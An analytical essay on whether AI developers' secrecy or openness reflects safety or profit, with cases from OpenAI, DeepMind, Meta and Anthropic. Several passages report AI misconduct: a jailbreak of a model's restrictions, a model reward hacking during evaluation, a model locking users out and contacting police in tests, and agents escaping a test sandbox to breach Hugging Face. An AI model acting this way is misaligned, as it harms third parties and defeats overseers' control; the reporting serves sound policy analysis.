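Suppose that releasing a model's weights would cost a company 5 units of profit and cause 20 units of harm, a tenth of which the company would bear. Restricting the model is then worth 7 units to the company, 5 in preserved profit and 2 in avoided harm. If its next model is three times as profitable and three times as dangerous, restriction is worth 21 units, 15 in profit and 6 in avoided harm. The company can truthfully say that the danger has tripled, but it would restrict the model to protect its profit even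 if there were no danger.

Society has to count all 60 units of harm that release would add and everything that people would gain from it. If they would gain 80 units, society would be better off with the weights public, and the company is too secretive. Commey points out that besides protecting subscription revenue, hosted access gives the company data about its users and keeps customers dependent on it. Defenders who go without the model bear much of the loss.

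Now suppose a different company earns its money from a platform, and releasing the same model would bring it 10 more units of profit. Its share of the harm is still 6 units, so it gains 4 by releasing. If people would gain only 40 units from the release, society would lose 20, and this company is too open. According to Commey, a release can increase profit by turning a company's model into a technical standard, attracting other firms to build products around it, or undercutting a competitor that charges for something similar. Where liability is weak, the victims of misuse bear most of the harm.

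A developer's business model gives some idea of which mistake it is likely to make. A company that sells access is more likely to be too secretive, and a platform company is more likely to be too open. Cloud providers can profit either way. Commey recommends separately assessing the security benefits, the wider benefits of access, the laboratory's profits and the harm to others, because the laboratory's preference is a poor guide to what is best for society.

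### What an announcement is worth

Likelihood ratios apply to announcements as well as to test results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that releasing a model would enable serious harm. If it would, the developer would say "too dangerous to release" 90% of the time. If it wouldn't, the developer might still say so 60% of the time, because the warning brings attention or protects revenue. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the announcement raises the probability of serious harm from 20% to only about 27%.

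If the announcement is costly to the developer, perhaps because it has to cancel a launch, the developer might make a false one only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and the same announcement raises the probability to about 69%.

A developer might even issue the warning regardless of the facts. The ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 20%. A warning would lower the probability only if the developer were more likely to give it about a harmless model than about a dangerous one, and it is hard to see why any developer would be. If a company profits from its warning, that is a good reason to ignore the warning and look at the other evidence, but it is no reason to think the model is safe.

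The announcement is also much weaker evidence once an independent test result is available. Suppose outside testers publish a result with a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability that the danger is real from 20% to 60%. The developer would then probably announce a restriction in either case, say 95% of the time if the danger is real and 90% if it is not. The announcement's ratio is now about 1.06, which raises the probability only from 60% to 61%. Someone who treated the announcement as separate evidence with a ratio of 9 would arrive at 93%, mostly by counting the same test twice.

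People who doubted Anthropic's motives could still take Mythos Preview seriously, because anyone who accepted the evidence from software maintainers and AISI had little need to decide how far to trust the company.

### Questions to ask when a policy changes

Often there is no independent result, so outsiders have to judge a policy change from what the company says and does. Six questions can help, but any of the answers can mislead.

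| Question | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company name a specific new observation? | Others can dispute a particular result more easily than a general worry | The company may pick its most alarming result, or may have good reason to keep a dangerous one secret |
| Did the change follow that observation, or a change in competition, funding or law? | A decision that comes straight after a rival's launch may be a response to the rival | Several things may change in the same month, and companies choose when to publish results |
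| Would the same observation have led a firm with opposite interests to the same choice? | Revenue is a poor explanation for a choice that such firms share | They rarely have the same evidence or equally capable models |
| Did the company write down its criterion beforehand? | It is harder to fit the criterion to a decision already made | The criterion may be vague, and the company can rewrite it |
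| Does the company bear a cost? | Companies seldom give up money for a claim they do not believe | Publicity may repay the cost, and companies also bear costs for commercial reasons |
| Can outsiders check? | A check does not depend on the company's honesty | Testers may need the company's permission, and publishing some details could be dangerous |

A test of whether new evidence led a company to restrict its research is useful only if the result would probably have been different had the company's incentives changed but not the evidence. If a company always has some frightening result it could publish, publishing one a week before a restriction shows little about why it imposed the restriction.

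OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted their strongest cyber models. But all three sell access to hosted models and so share an interest in restriction, which makes their agreement less convincing. The case for restriction would be stronger if a company that normally releases its model weights reached the same conclusion from the same tests.

Commey proposes that developers write a memorandum for each release, which would make criteria harder to change after the fact. It should state how far ahead the developer is looking, which groups the decision affects, how likely each group is to get the capability with and without release, and what would reopen the decision. Commey's triggers for reopening it are new foreign weights, falling costs, signs that users are removing safeguards, and a failure to put promised protections in place.

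None of these triggers concerns the developer's finances. If a developer reopened a decision just after a competitor cut its prices, and none of the triggers had occurred, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a commercial motive. But a company can abandon a written commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

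### GPT-4's missing details

OpenAI gave both kinds of reason for withholding details of GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes exam results, such as a score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and describes risks such as disinformation and cyber attacks. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the training data. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

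OpenAI showed that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It plotted computing power on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so that readers could see that the method worked without learning how much computing power OpenAI had used.

OpenAI did not explain how publishing the number of parameters, for instance, would make any of the listed risks worse. It could easily have argued that rivals who knew the details could build similar models sooner, and that some of them might take less care over safety. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would leave out the same details, because they would help careful rivals too. The omissions therefore cannot show which reason mattered more.

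Comparing OpenAI with a firm that had different interests does not settle the matter either. Meta had launched its open-weight Llama models a month earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). But Llama was weaker, with OpenAI reporting 84.2% for it and 95.3% for GPT-4 on a test of common-sense reasoning. Meta's openness about Llama is therefore not good evidence that it would have been as open about a model like GPT-4.

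OpenAI deserves some credit for mentioning competition, since a company that wanted only to look responsible could have mentioned safety alone. It also sensibly planned to show more details to outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. But the report does not name these advisers or promise to publish their advice, so readers could not use it to check OpenAI's decision. Although the report is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to protect its lead, it is very weak evidence that the missing details were dangerous.

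### Papers held back at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) writes that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

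The best clue to a lab's motive is which papers it withholds. A policy meant to prevent misuse should mainly affect papers that would help people do harm. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that DeepMind also held back work in which Google's models performed worse. Such a paper gives an attacker almost nothing, though it might embarrass Google or put off customers.

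The length of the embargo also suggests a commercial motive. Six months is a useful lead over competitors, but the delay makes a dangerous method safer to publish only if somebody builds a defence in the meantime, and setting a fixed date does not ensure that anyone will.

The researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The commercial explanation fits this less well, since a company that only wanted to beat OpenAI might have been glad to publish such work. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to let OpenAI fix the weaknesses first, as security researchers often do.

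DeepMind reportedly imposed the embargo to keep competitors from benefiting from its research, so it was not exaggerating a danger. Outsiders may still misread the silence. Someone who assumes that leading laboratories withhold only dangerous work will take every missing paper as a sign of a dangerous discovery. But a paper may also be missing because it contains a valuable technique or a disappointing score, or because nobody had time to write it.

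DeepMind may also have lost staff because of its secrecy. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical workers. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, but Nolan's interviews also point to better pay elsewhere and low morale. If the rules did drive people away, a commercial policy did DeepMind real harm, so the fact that a restriction harms a lab does not by itself prove that the motive is safety.

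Google also made its safety work hard to check around the same time. It had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. But according to Fortune (2025), it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how developers built and tested a model, and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* points out that outsiders could not tell in the meantime whether Google had found dangerous capabilities or had even tested for them. It adds that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

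### Meta closes its best model, then opens a version of it

Meta used to resemble the platform company in the earlier example. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. Fortune (2025) recalled this remark that July, when Meta seemed to be changing its position on releasing its models.

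In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly. That would be important if true, but he gave no measurement and did not say what result would lead Meta to withhold a model, so outsiders could not judge whether the observation justified more caution.

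Meta's spending on AI had also given it more reason to charge for its models. After critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions, Meta reorganised its AI laboratories. In June 2025, it spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, and it began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*.

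When Meta launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it kept the weights closed. The Decoder linked this to Meta's need to earn back its spending. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* similarly describes a turn towards models that Meta could keep to itself and charge for.

There was also a real safety reason to offer Muse Spark only as a service. Meta reported that the model reliably refused dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, and credited this to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in the surrounding system. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without those guardrails, so a downloaded Muse Spark would have lost one of its three protections. But Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said at the same time that the company planned to open-source future versions. Those would presumably be more capable,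 so danger makes sense as the main reason for closing Muse Spark only if Meta also expected its safeguards to improve.

Six months later, on 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because others would be able to modify and run it. It also said the model had met release criteria based on the company's own safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Zuckerberg had announced in August that an independent board would approve such criteria and review whether releases met them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports.

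This is much better than the 2025 letter, because Meta described a procedure before the release and named a change that addressed a known weakness. But the public mainly has Meta's word that the model passed. An outside check is especially desirable because, according to Fortune (2026), Meta has admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores.

Circumstances had also changed between April and October, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports Meta's own results, in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test and Kimi K3 scored 85, though Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using tools. If people could already download a model about as capable, releasing Muse Spark Open added less danger.

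Kimi K3 also gave Meta a commercial reason to release its own weights. Cheap Chinese models had pushed American companies to cut their prices, TechCentral.ie reports, and in August Zuckerberg presented Meta's open models as the American answer to them. Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum and reassure investors. A rival's strong open-weight model is both a substitute and a competitor, so its release changes the marginal risk and the incentives at the same time. Asking whether Meta responded to the evidence or to the competition therefore does not help.

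Meta's choice to keep offering its stronger Muse Wonder models only as a service is also weak evidence of its motives, because they are probably both its most dangerous models and its most valuable ones. To learn whether safety or profit guides Meta, we would need to see it decide about a model for which the two conflict. Withholding a dangerous model with little commercial value would be good evidence that safety came first, and so would releasing a harmless model that it could have sold at a high price. Meta's decisions so far fit a commercial explanation at least as well as a safety one. Each could still have been right, because whether the weights of Muse Spark Open should be public depends on what people can do with them, not on why Meta published them.

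### Critics, testers and staff have interests too

A company that gives away its model weights has an incentive to play down danger. In July 2026, Zuckerberg began an advertising campaign that presents Meta as an optimist. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes a video contrasting Meta with competitors who, it claims, promote fear. In August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* asked whether superintelligence would be restricted to a few institutions or empower everyone, a framing that favours companies with open models.

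Reassurance from an open-weight developer is weak evidence that its model is safe, but a warning would be strong evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer would publicly call its model too dangerous to release 30% of the time if the model were dangerous and 2% of the time if it were not. A warning would then be 15 times as likely if the model were dangerous, and would raise the probability of danger from 20% to about 79%. Without a warning, the probability would fall only to about 15%, because the developer would usually stay quiet even if the model were dangerous.

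The same reasoning applies to parts of an argument. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* reports that Zuckerberg thinks broad access to powerful AI can address many cyber risks, but that governments and other institutions should coordinate on biological ones. The concession about biology does not help Meta sell openness, so it is better evidence of what he believes. His claim about cyber risks serves Meta, but it may also be true. That depends mostly on how quickly defenders can find and repair flaws, which Meta's motives do not affect.

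People who criticise secrecy may themselves gain from openness. The chief executive of Iris.ai, an AI start-up, warned that DeepMind's publication rules would slow innovation. Start-ups benefit from research that larger companies pay for and publish, so Iris.ai had an interest in opposing the rules. But the warning is also supported by a good example, because most of today's AI tools use the transformer, which Google's researchers designed.

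Safety groups and those who write about them have the opposite incentive, because donations and attention are easier to get when the danger seems large. Transformer's article on transparency quotes Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who worried that companies would break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI reached high risk levels within a few years. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder and that the writer's partner worked at Google DeepMind, so readers can look for the same view among people without those ties. It also cites the researcher Gary Marcus, who told the US Senate that independent oversight was vital. His support is more persuasive because he is usually sceptical of AI safety concerns.

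Outside testers can have conflicting incentives. They may need a developer's permission to test its next model, which discourages harsh conclusions. But alarming results increase the demand for testing. We cannot assume these pressures cancel out, so it helps to know who paid for a test and who could block its publication. OpenAI, for example, could block publication of parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

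Employees who own shares in their company gain when its value rises, and impressive claims about its models may raise it. They also have a reason to dislike findings that would delay a launch. Researchers have a further incentive to publish because papers build their reputations. People who leave a company may still have a stake in how its work is judged. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's August 2026 analysis, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so a former employee who criticises DeepMind may own shares in a competitor.

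In June 2026, Amazon researchers said they had used particular prompts to get around some of the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive discussed the model with US officials, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Sherwood News. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the warning threatened its own investment, which makes it more credible. Anthropic played down the weakness and said the technique might also work on other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That reply served Anthropic's interests, but an independent tester with the prompts could check the claim by trying them on both models.

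## Should methods, measurements and safety findings be published alike?

Methods, measurements and safety findings help different people, so two companies with the same motives could still be right to publish different things.

### Methods and the leader's head start

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) looks separately at openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and developers' goals. He expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. When one laboratory publishes a better training method, others can adopt it at little extra cost instead of going without it or paying to rediscover it. Companies may invest less in research that rivals can copy, but they also have reasons to publish, such as attracting scientists who want others to read their work.

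The long-term effects are harder to judge. Openness about methods probably speeds progress, which brings the benefits sooner but leaves less time to prepare for the risks. Bostrom thinks that whether this is worthwhile may depend on whose welfare counts. Someone who is ill today may need a cure soon, but for the many people who might live in later centuries, avoiding a catastrophe matters more than a few years' delay.

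Openness can also tighten competition. Bostrom worries that around the time advanced AI arrives, the leading developer may lose the race if it uses any safety method that slows its work or reduces performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory is 12 months ahead and a safety method would delay it by 6 months. It can use the method and still be first. But if publishing its training methods cuts its lead to 3 months, using the safety method would put it 3 months behind.

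Now suppose the laboratory is only one month ahead. It cannot spend 6 months on safety and stay in front, whether or not it publishes. Close rivals would also probably find the same training methods soon. So publishing a method takes less time away from safety work when the laboratory's lead is short than when it is long.

This seems to describe the leading American companies, which were only weeks apart in AISI's network tests, better than the open-weight developers, who were months behind. Keeping a method from the open-weight developers could therefore preserve a lead of several months, but the race is a safety reason for secrecy only if the leaders would spend those months on safety rather than on winning customers.

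Companies have the strongest commercial reason to hide their methods when they are nearly level with their rivals, because one good method can then decide who has the best product. But this is also when hiding methods does the least to protect time for safety work.

The risk of misuse, which Bostrom's argument about racing does not cover, can justify withholding a method even when no rival is close. A technique that makes small models much stronger helps anyone with a laptop and a downloaded model. Very few criminals could use a technique that only improves training on tens of thousands of processors, though a hostile government might.

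### Christiano's case for publishing measurements

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was plausibly good in both the short and the long term, but he was less sure about openness on capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives one reason for doubt. In its mathematical model, teams can give up safety for speed, and the danger grows as they learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. But the model assumes that the fastest team always wins and that only the winner's caution matters. If luck also affects who wins, a team that knows it is slightly behind has less reason to take risks.

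The alignment researcher Christiano (2023) argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that sharing such information makes powerful AI much less risky, even if it attracts more investment. He focuses mainly on agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in steps. He wants evaluators to share their tests, their results and descriptions of what the agents do well and badly. He would even have them share small improvements in an agent's design when these are hard to separate from the results.

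Christiano's main reason is that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. Developers decide how well to guard a model partly by estimating what a thief could do with it. Governments tend to act when they learn of dangerous abilities. Even a careful developer can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model cannot tell a test from real use. He guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

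The obvious objection is that impressive results attract money and show researchers what to work on next. Christiano accepts this but gives several reasons to think the effect is small. The people most eager to build larger models were already spending so much that extra enthusiasm would add little. They also knew their own models well, so published results would teach outsiders more than insiders. Some ideas are also hard to keep secret. Within two months of OpenAI releasing GPT-3, several people independently discovered that having a model write out its reasoning helps.

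Christiano also thinks that faster progress now slows later progress, because developers use up the easiest improvements. He guesses that speeding up agents by one day in 2023 would give back half a day later. A day when AI systems are very powerful is worth perhaps twice as much for safety research, so on these figures the half day makes up for the day lost. He is open to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days given back. At 0, the whole day is lost, while at 0.9 there is a net gain equivalent to 0.8 days.

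Overall, he makes what he calls a wild guess that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the costs. He then answers three objections to acting on such a guess:

- Some people would stay silent to be safe. Christiano replies that limiting public understanding could itself be catastrophic, so silence is not a safe default.
- A small group should not act against the judgement of others. He agrees, but believes that most AI safety researchers favour sharing, and says he would become more doubtful if he learned that a relevant community opposed it.
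- It looks suspicious that all his arguments point the same way. He answers that he encouraged ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, to do this work because he already thought the benefits were much larger than the costs.

Later evidence counts against one part of the argument. Christiano expected agents built from steps that people can read to be safer than larger models trained on whole tasks. He thought these agents might become as useful as humans before they showed serious reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how their work is scored. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure it properly. Christiano's guess of five to ten does not depend on this point, because it was about information on AI capabilities in general.

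His numbers were guesses even in 2023, and they need revising now. By his reasoning, a day of acceleration does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2023, because later days are more valuable and some of them have arrived. But companies now invest so much that one more published score probably attracts little extra money. The argument that outsiders gain most from measurements still seems strong, because they have no other way to learn what an unreleased model can do.

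### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI published the kind of figures that AI companies usually treat as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how well successive models predicted text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of data.

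Perplexity is a score for these predictions, and lower is better. The explainer *Perplexity* gives the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *q*),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *q* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The sum covers all *N* tokens.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so its average uncertainty is the same as if each token were one of four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is 1.39 nats with natural logarithms or 2 bits with base-2 logarithms.

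OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities. Developers usually give this loss in nats, but the table converts the figures both ways.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity if in nats | Perplexity if in bits | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 | Results on open mathematical problems |

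These small differences add up over a long text. If the figures are in nats, the model at 0.76 would give a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 would.

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after an upgrade to the model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki also links scores below 0.8 to major advances in cybersecurity.

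### Why OpenAI published the figures

Pachocki admits that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. He thinks the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this disadvantage, and hopes that perplexity can help developers agree on common limits.

He also has a scientific reason. Models soon master most benchmarks, so a test that was useful for GPT-3 may be useless for its successors. But developers have used perplexity for many years, and he expects it to remain informative even as AI systems do more of the research. According to Free Press Journal, he thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

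OpenAI published a measurement without the method that produced it. Rivals cannot build a better model from the number 0.76, but the curve may still encourage them to spend more on pretraining, because it shows that OpenAI's scores began to improve quickly again in 2026. Christiano's critics worry about this effect, though the largest developers probably knew from their own work that pretraining could still improve.

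OpenAI's decision is a credible signal because it helps competitors, but the figures also publicize the company's progress, so the decision may have hurt it less than it seems.

### What the figures leave out

Pachocki names four limitations of perplexity scores, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes them at length. One is that developers use different test texts and training data, so outsiders cannot simply compare their scores. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

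Even scores from one company may not be comparable if it changes its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, a total of 900. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 900, but the average rises to 1.00, which makes the model look worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters would avoid the problem.

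OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this change. If it does not, the curve may understate progress after GPT-4.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. He says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A developer therefore cannot tell from a falling score whether to worry about biology or software. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

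His third limit is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Training a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A government that looked only at this graph would have thought GPT-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-4.

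The last limit is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only about 17% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as it nears the minimum, even though each small gain there may mean a larger gain in intelligence.

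According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured perplexity and not from a real change in progress. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. The data comes from OpenAI's own code, which Pachocki says is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

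Ord's doubt matters because the recent steep part of the curve is the main new evidence in Pachocki's post. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published numbers because they do not have the code. OpenAI could hardly publish that code as a permanent test, since future models might train on it. But it could let outside testers run the same series of models on several fresh texts and count the errors per character. If the curve had much the same shape on all of them, it would be unlikely to be an accident of measurement.

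### Why companies hold back safety findings

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was good in both the short and the long term, but companies have several reasons to keep safety findings private. Some are ordinary. Writing a paper takes researchers away from other work, and many internal results are too small or unfinished to justify the effort.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold safety findings. Business customers want reliable models, so a company that knows how to prevent a common failure has something to sell. A finding about a failure can also attract regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) disclosed that in tests involving serious wrongdoing by users, the model sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Critics attacked Anthropic over this behaviour, but a company that had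 not run such tests, or had not published the results, would have avoided the criticism.

Some safety research also improves capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed the technique to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made language models much easier to sell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

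Publishing a technique that makes models follow instructions better is likely to help both careful and careless developers build better products. But withholding it leaves the careless ones with models that follow instructions less well. A laboratory therefore has to compare how much the technique would speed up its rivals with how much safer it would make their models, even if the work is labelled "safety research".

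A few findings are more directly dangerous, such as a way around a safeguard that the developer has not yet repaired. A test can also lose its value once its details are public, because developers may train later models on them, and those models might then recognise the test. Pachocki already expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

### What others lose when they cannot use or check a finding

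If a laboratory hides a way to prevent a failure, its competitors have to discover it themselves or release models without it. This is worst when many models share the failure. Customers can partly protect themselves by choosing the safer company's product, but the victim of an attack cannot choose which model the attacker uses.

Secrecy also makes safety claims harder to trust. Navaie argues that safety research needs more checking than ordinary AI research because it tries to show that something will not happen, which tests that find no failure cannot prove. An average score doesn't help much either, because a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still fail in the cases that matter most.

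In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but only one met the study's standard for transparency.

Ten papers are a small sample, and Navaie classified them alone. The 95% interval for independent checking runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the practice could be more common than the pilot suggests, but it is unlikely to be the norm. A larger study, with two people classifying each of at least 30 papers, was still in progress. The pilot covers only published research. Outsiders have even less chance to check results that a company announces without publishing the study.

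### Sharing the evidence and withholding the capability

To separate evidence from capability in practice, Navaie proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels, meant to reconcile openness with information hazards and commercial secrets. The ladder is part of a wider code for safety research that also includes a procedure for identifying information hazards and measures to stop researchers from gaming the rules.

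A ladder of disclosure levels lets a laboratory publish some parts of a study and restrict others. Suppose it claims that a new monitor catches 98% of an AI agent's attempts to steal data. It could publish the claim, the number and kinds of attempts, the false alarm rate and a description of the failures. It could share the recorded attempts with outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, and withhold the exact instructions that got past the monitor until it had fixed the weakness.

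Readers would then know what the laboratory had tested, and the reviewers could check the 98% figure. Someone who wanted to evade the monitor would learn much less. If the laboratory published only the figure, nobody could tell whether it had tried fifty obvious attacks or fifty thousand difficult ones.

The arrangement works less well when the evidence is itself dangerous. A convincing demonstration that a model can design a new pathogen might have to include the design. The public would then depend on the reviewers and would need to know who chose them, what they saw and whether the laboratory could block their conclusions. A company could also call an embarrassing result an information hazard, which is a good reason for someone else to settle disputed cases.

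The code is meant to let others inspect and challenge the research behind a safety claim. Navaie does not claim that following it would make a model safe. The pilot suggests that much published work does not yet meet even this modest aim.

### Public proofs from an unreleased model

OpenAI separated results from the capability behind them in a different way in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, as explained in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

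Mathematicians can use a correct theorem without access to the model that proved it, so publishing the manuscripts reduces what the public loses while OpenAI withholds the model. Proofs suit this arrangement unusually well. If the same model had found 722 flaws in hospital software, OpenAI could not have safely published them until the hospitals had installed fixes.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anyone can run the check without having to trust OpenAI. They still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, since a slightly different definition can make a hard problem easy. They should also check that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption.

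People have to check the other manuscripts. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and specialists may need months to check a long argument. As with the flaws that Mythos Preview found, a model can produce results much faster than people can check them.

Even when a proof is perfect, outsiders cannot tell from the manuscript how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used or how much help it had from people. With 722 successes, the model would be very reliable if it had tried 1,000 problems, but it would have failed more than 99% of the time if it had tried 100,000, though the successes could still be important.

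The manuscripts are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI, working with this model, can produce new mathematics, but weak evidence of how often the model succeeds alone, and even weaker evidence of whether it would be dangerous to release. OpenAI could provide better evidence without sharing the weights or the training method. Independent mathematicians could choose unpublished problems, and OpenAI could agree in advance on the time, computing power and human help allowed. OpenAI would then have to submit every attempt, including the failures.

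## Is a model safer when it is kept inside the laboratory?

OpenAI published its model's proofs but kept the model on its own computers. A developer's use of its own unreleased model is called internal deployment. Internal deployment does a lot to prevent misuse by outsiders, who cannot send requests to a model that only employees can reach. It does much less to reduce three other risks.

- The model may do something harmful itself. An AI agent that writes code and uses a network can damage other people's systems even if everyone who works with it means well.
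- Someone may steal the model. It is an especially valuable target when nobody can download anything as good, and a thief may get an early version that has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests.
- A few firms may be able to do far more than everyone else realises. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets access to the strongest models "a new form of power". When a firm keeps a model entirely to itself, outsiders may not even know that it exists.

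### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of an unreleased model causing harm. OpenAI had given its agents broad hacking assignments to measure how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to stay in an isolated test area, but they got out.

OpenAI's investigation, published in August, found that an internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) adds that OpenAI had trained the internal model to be more persistent than many other models and to work more closely with other agents. A rule based on size alone would therefore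 not have singled it out.

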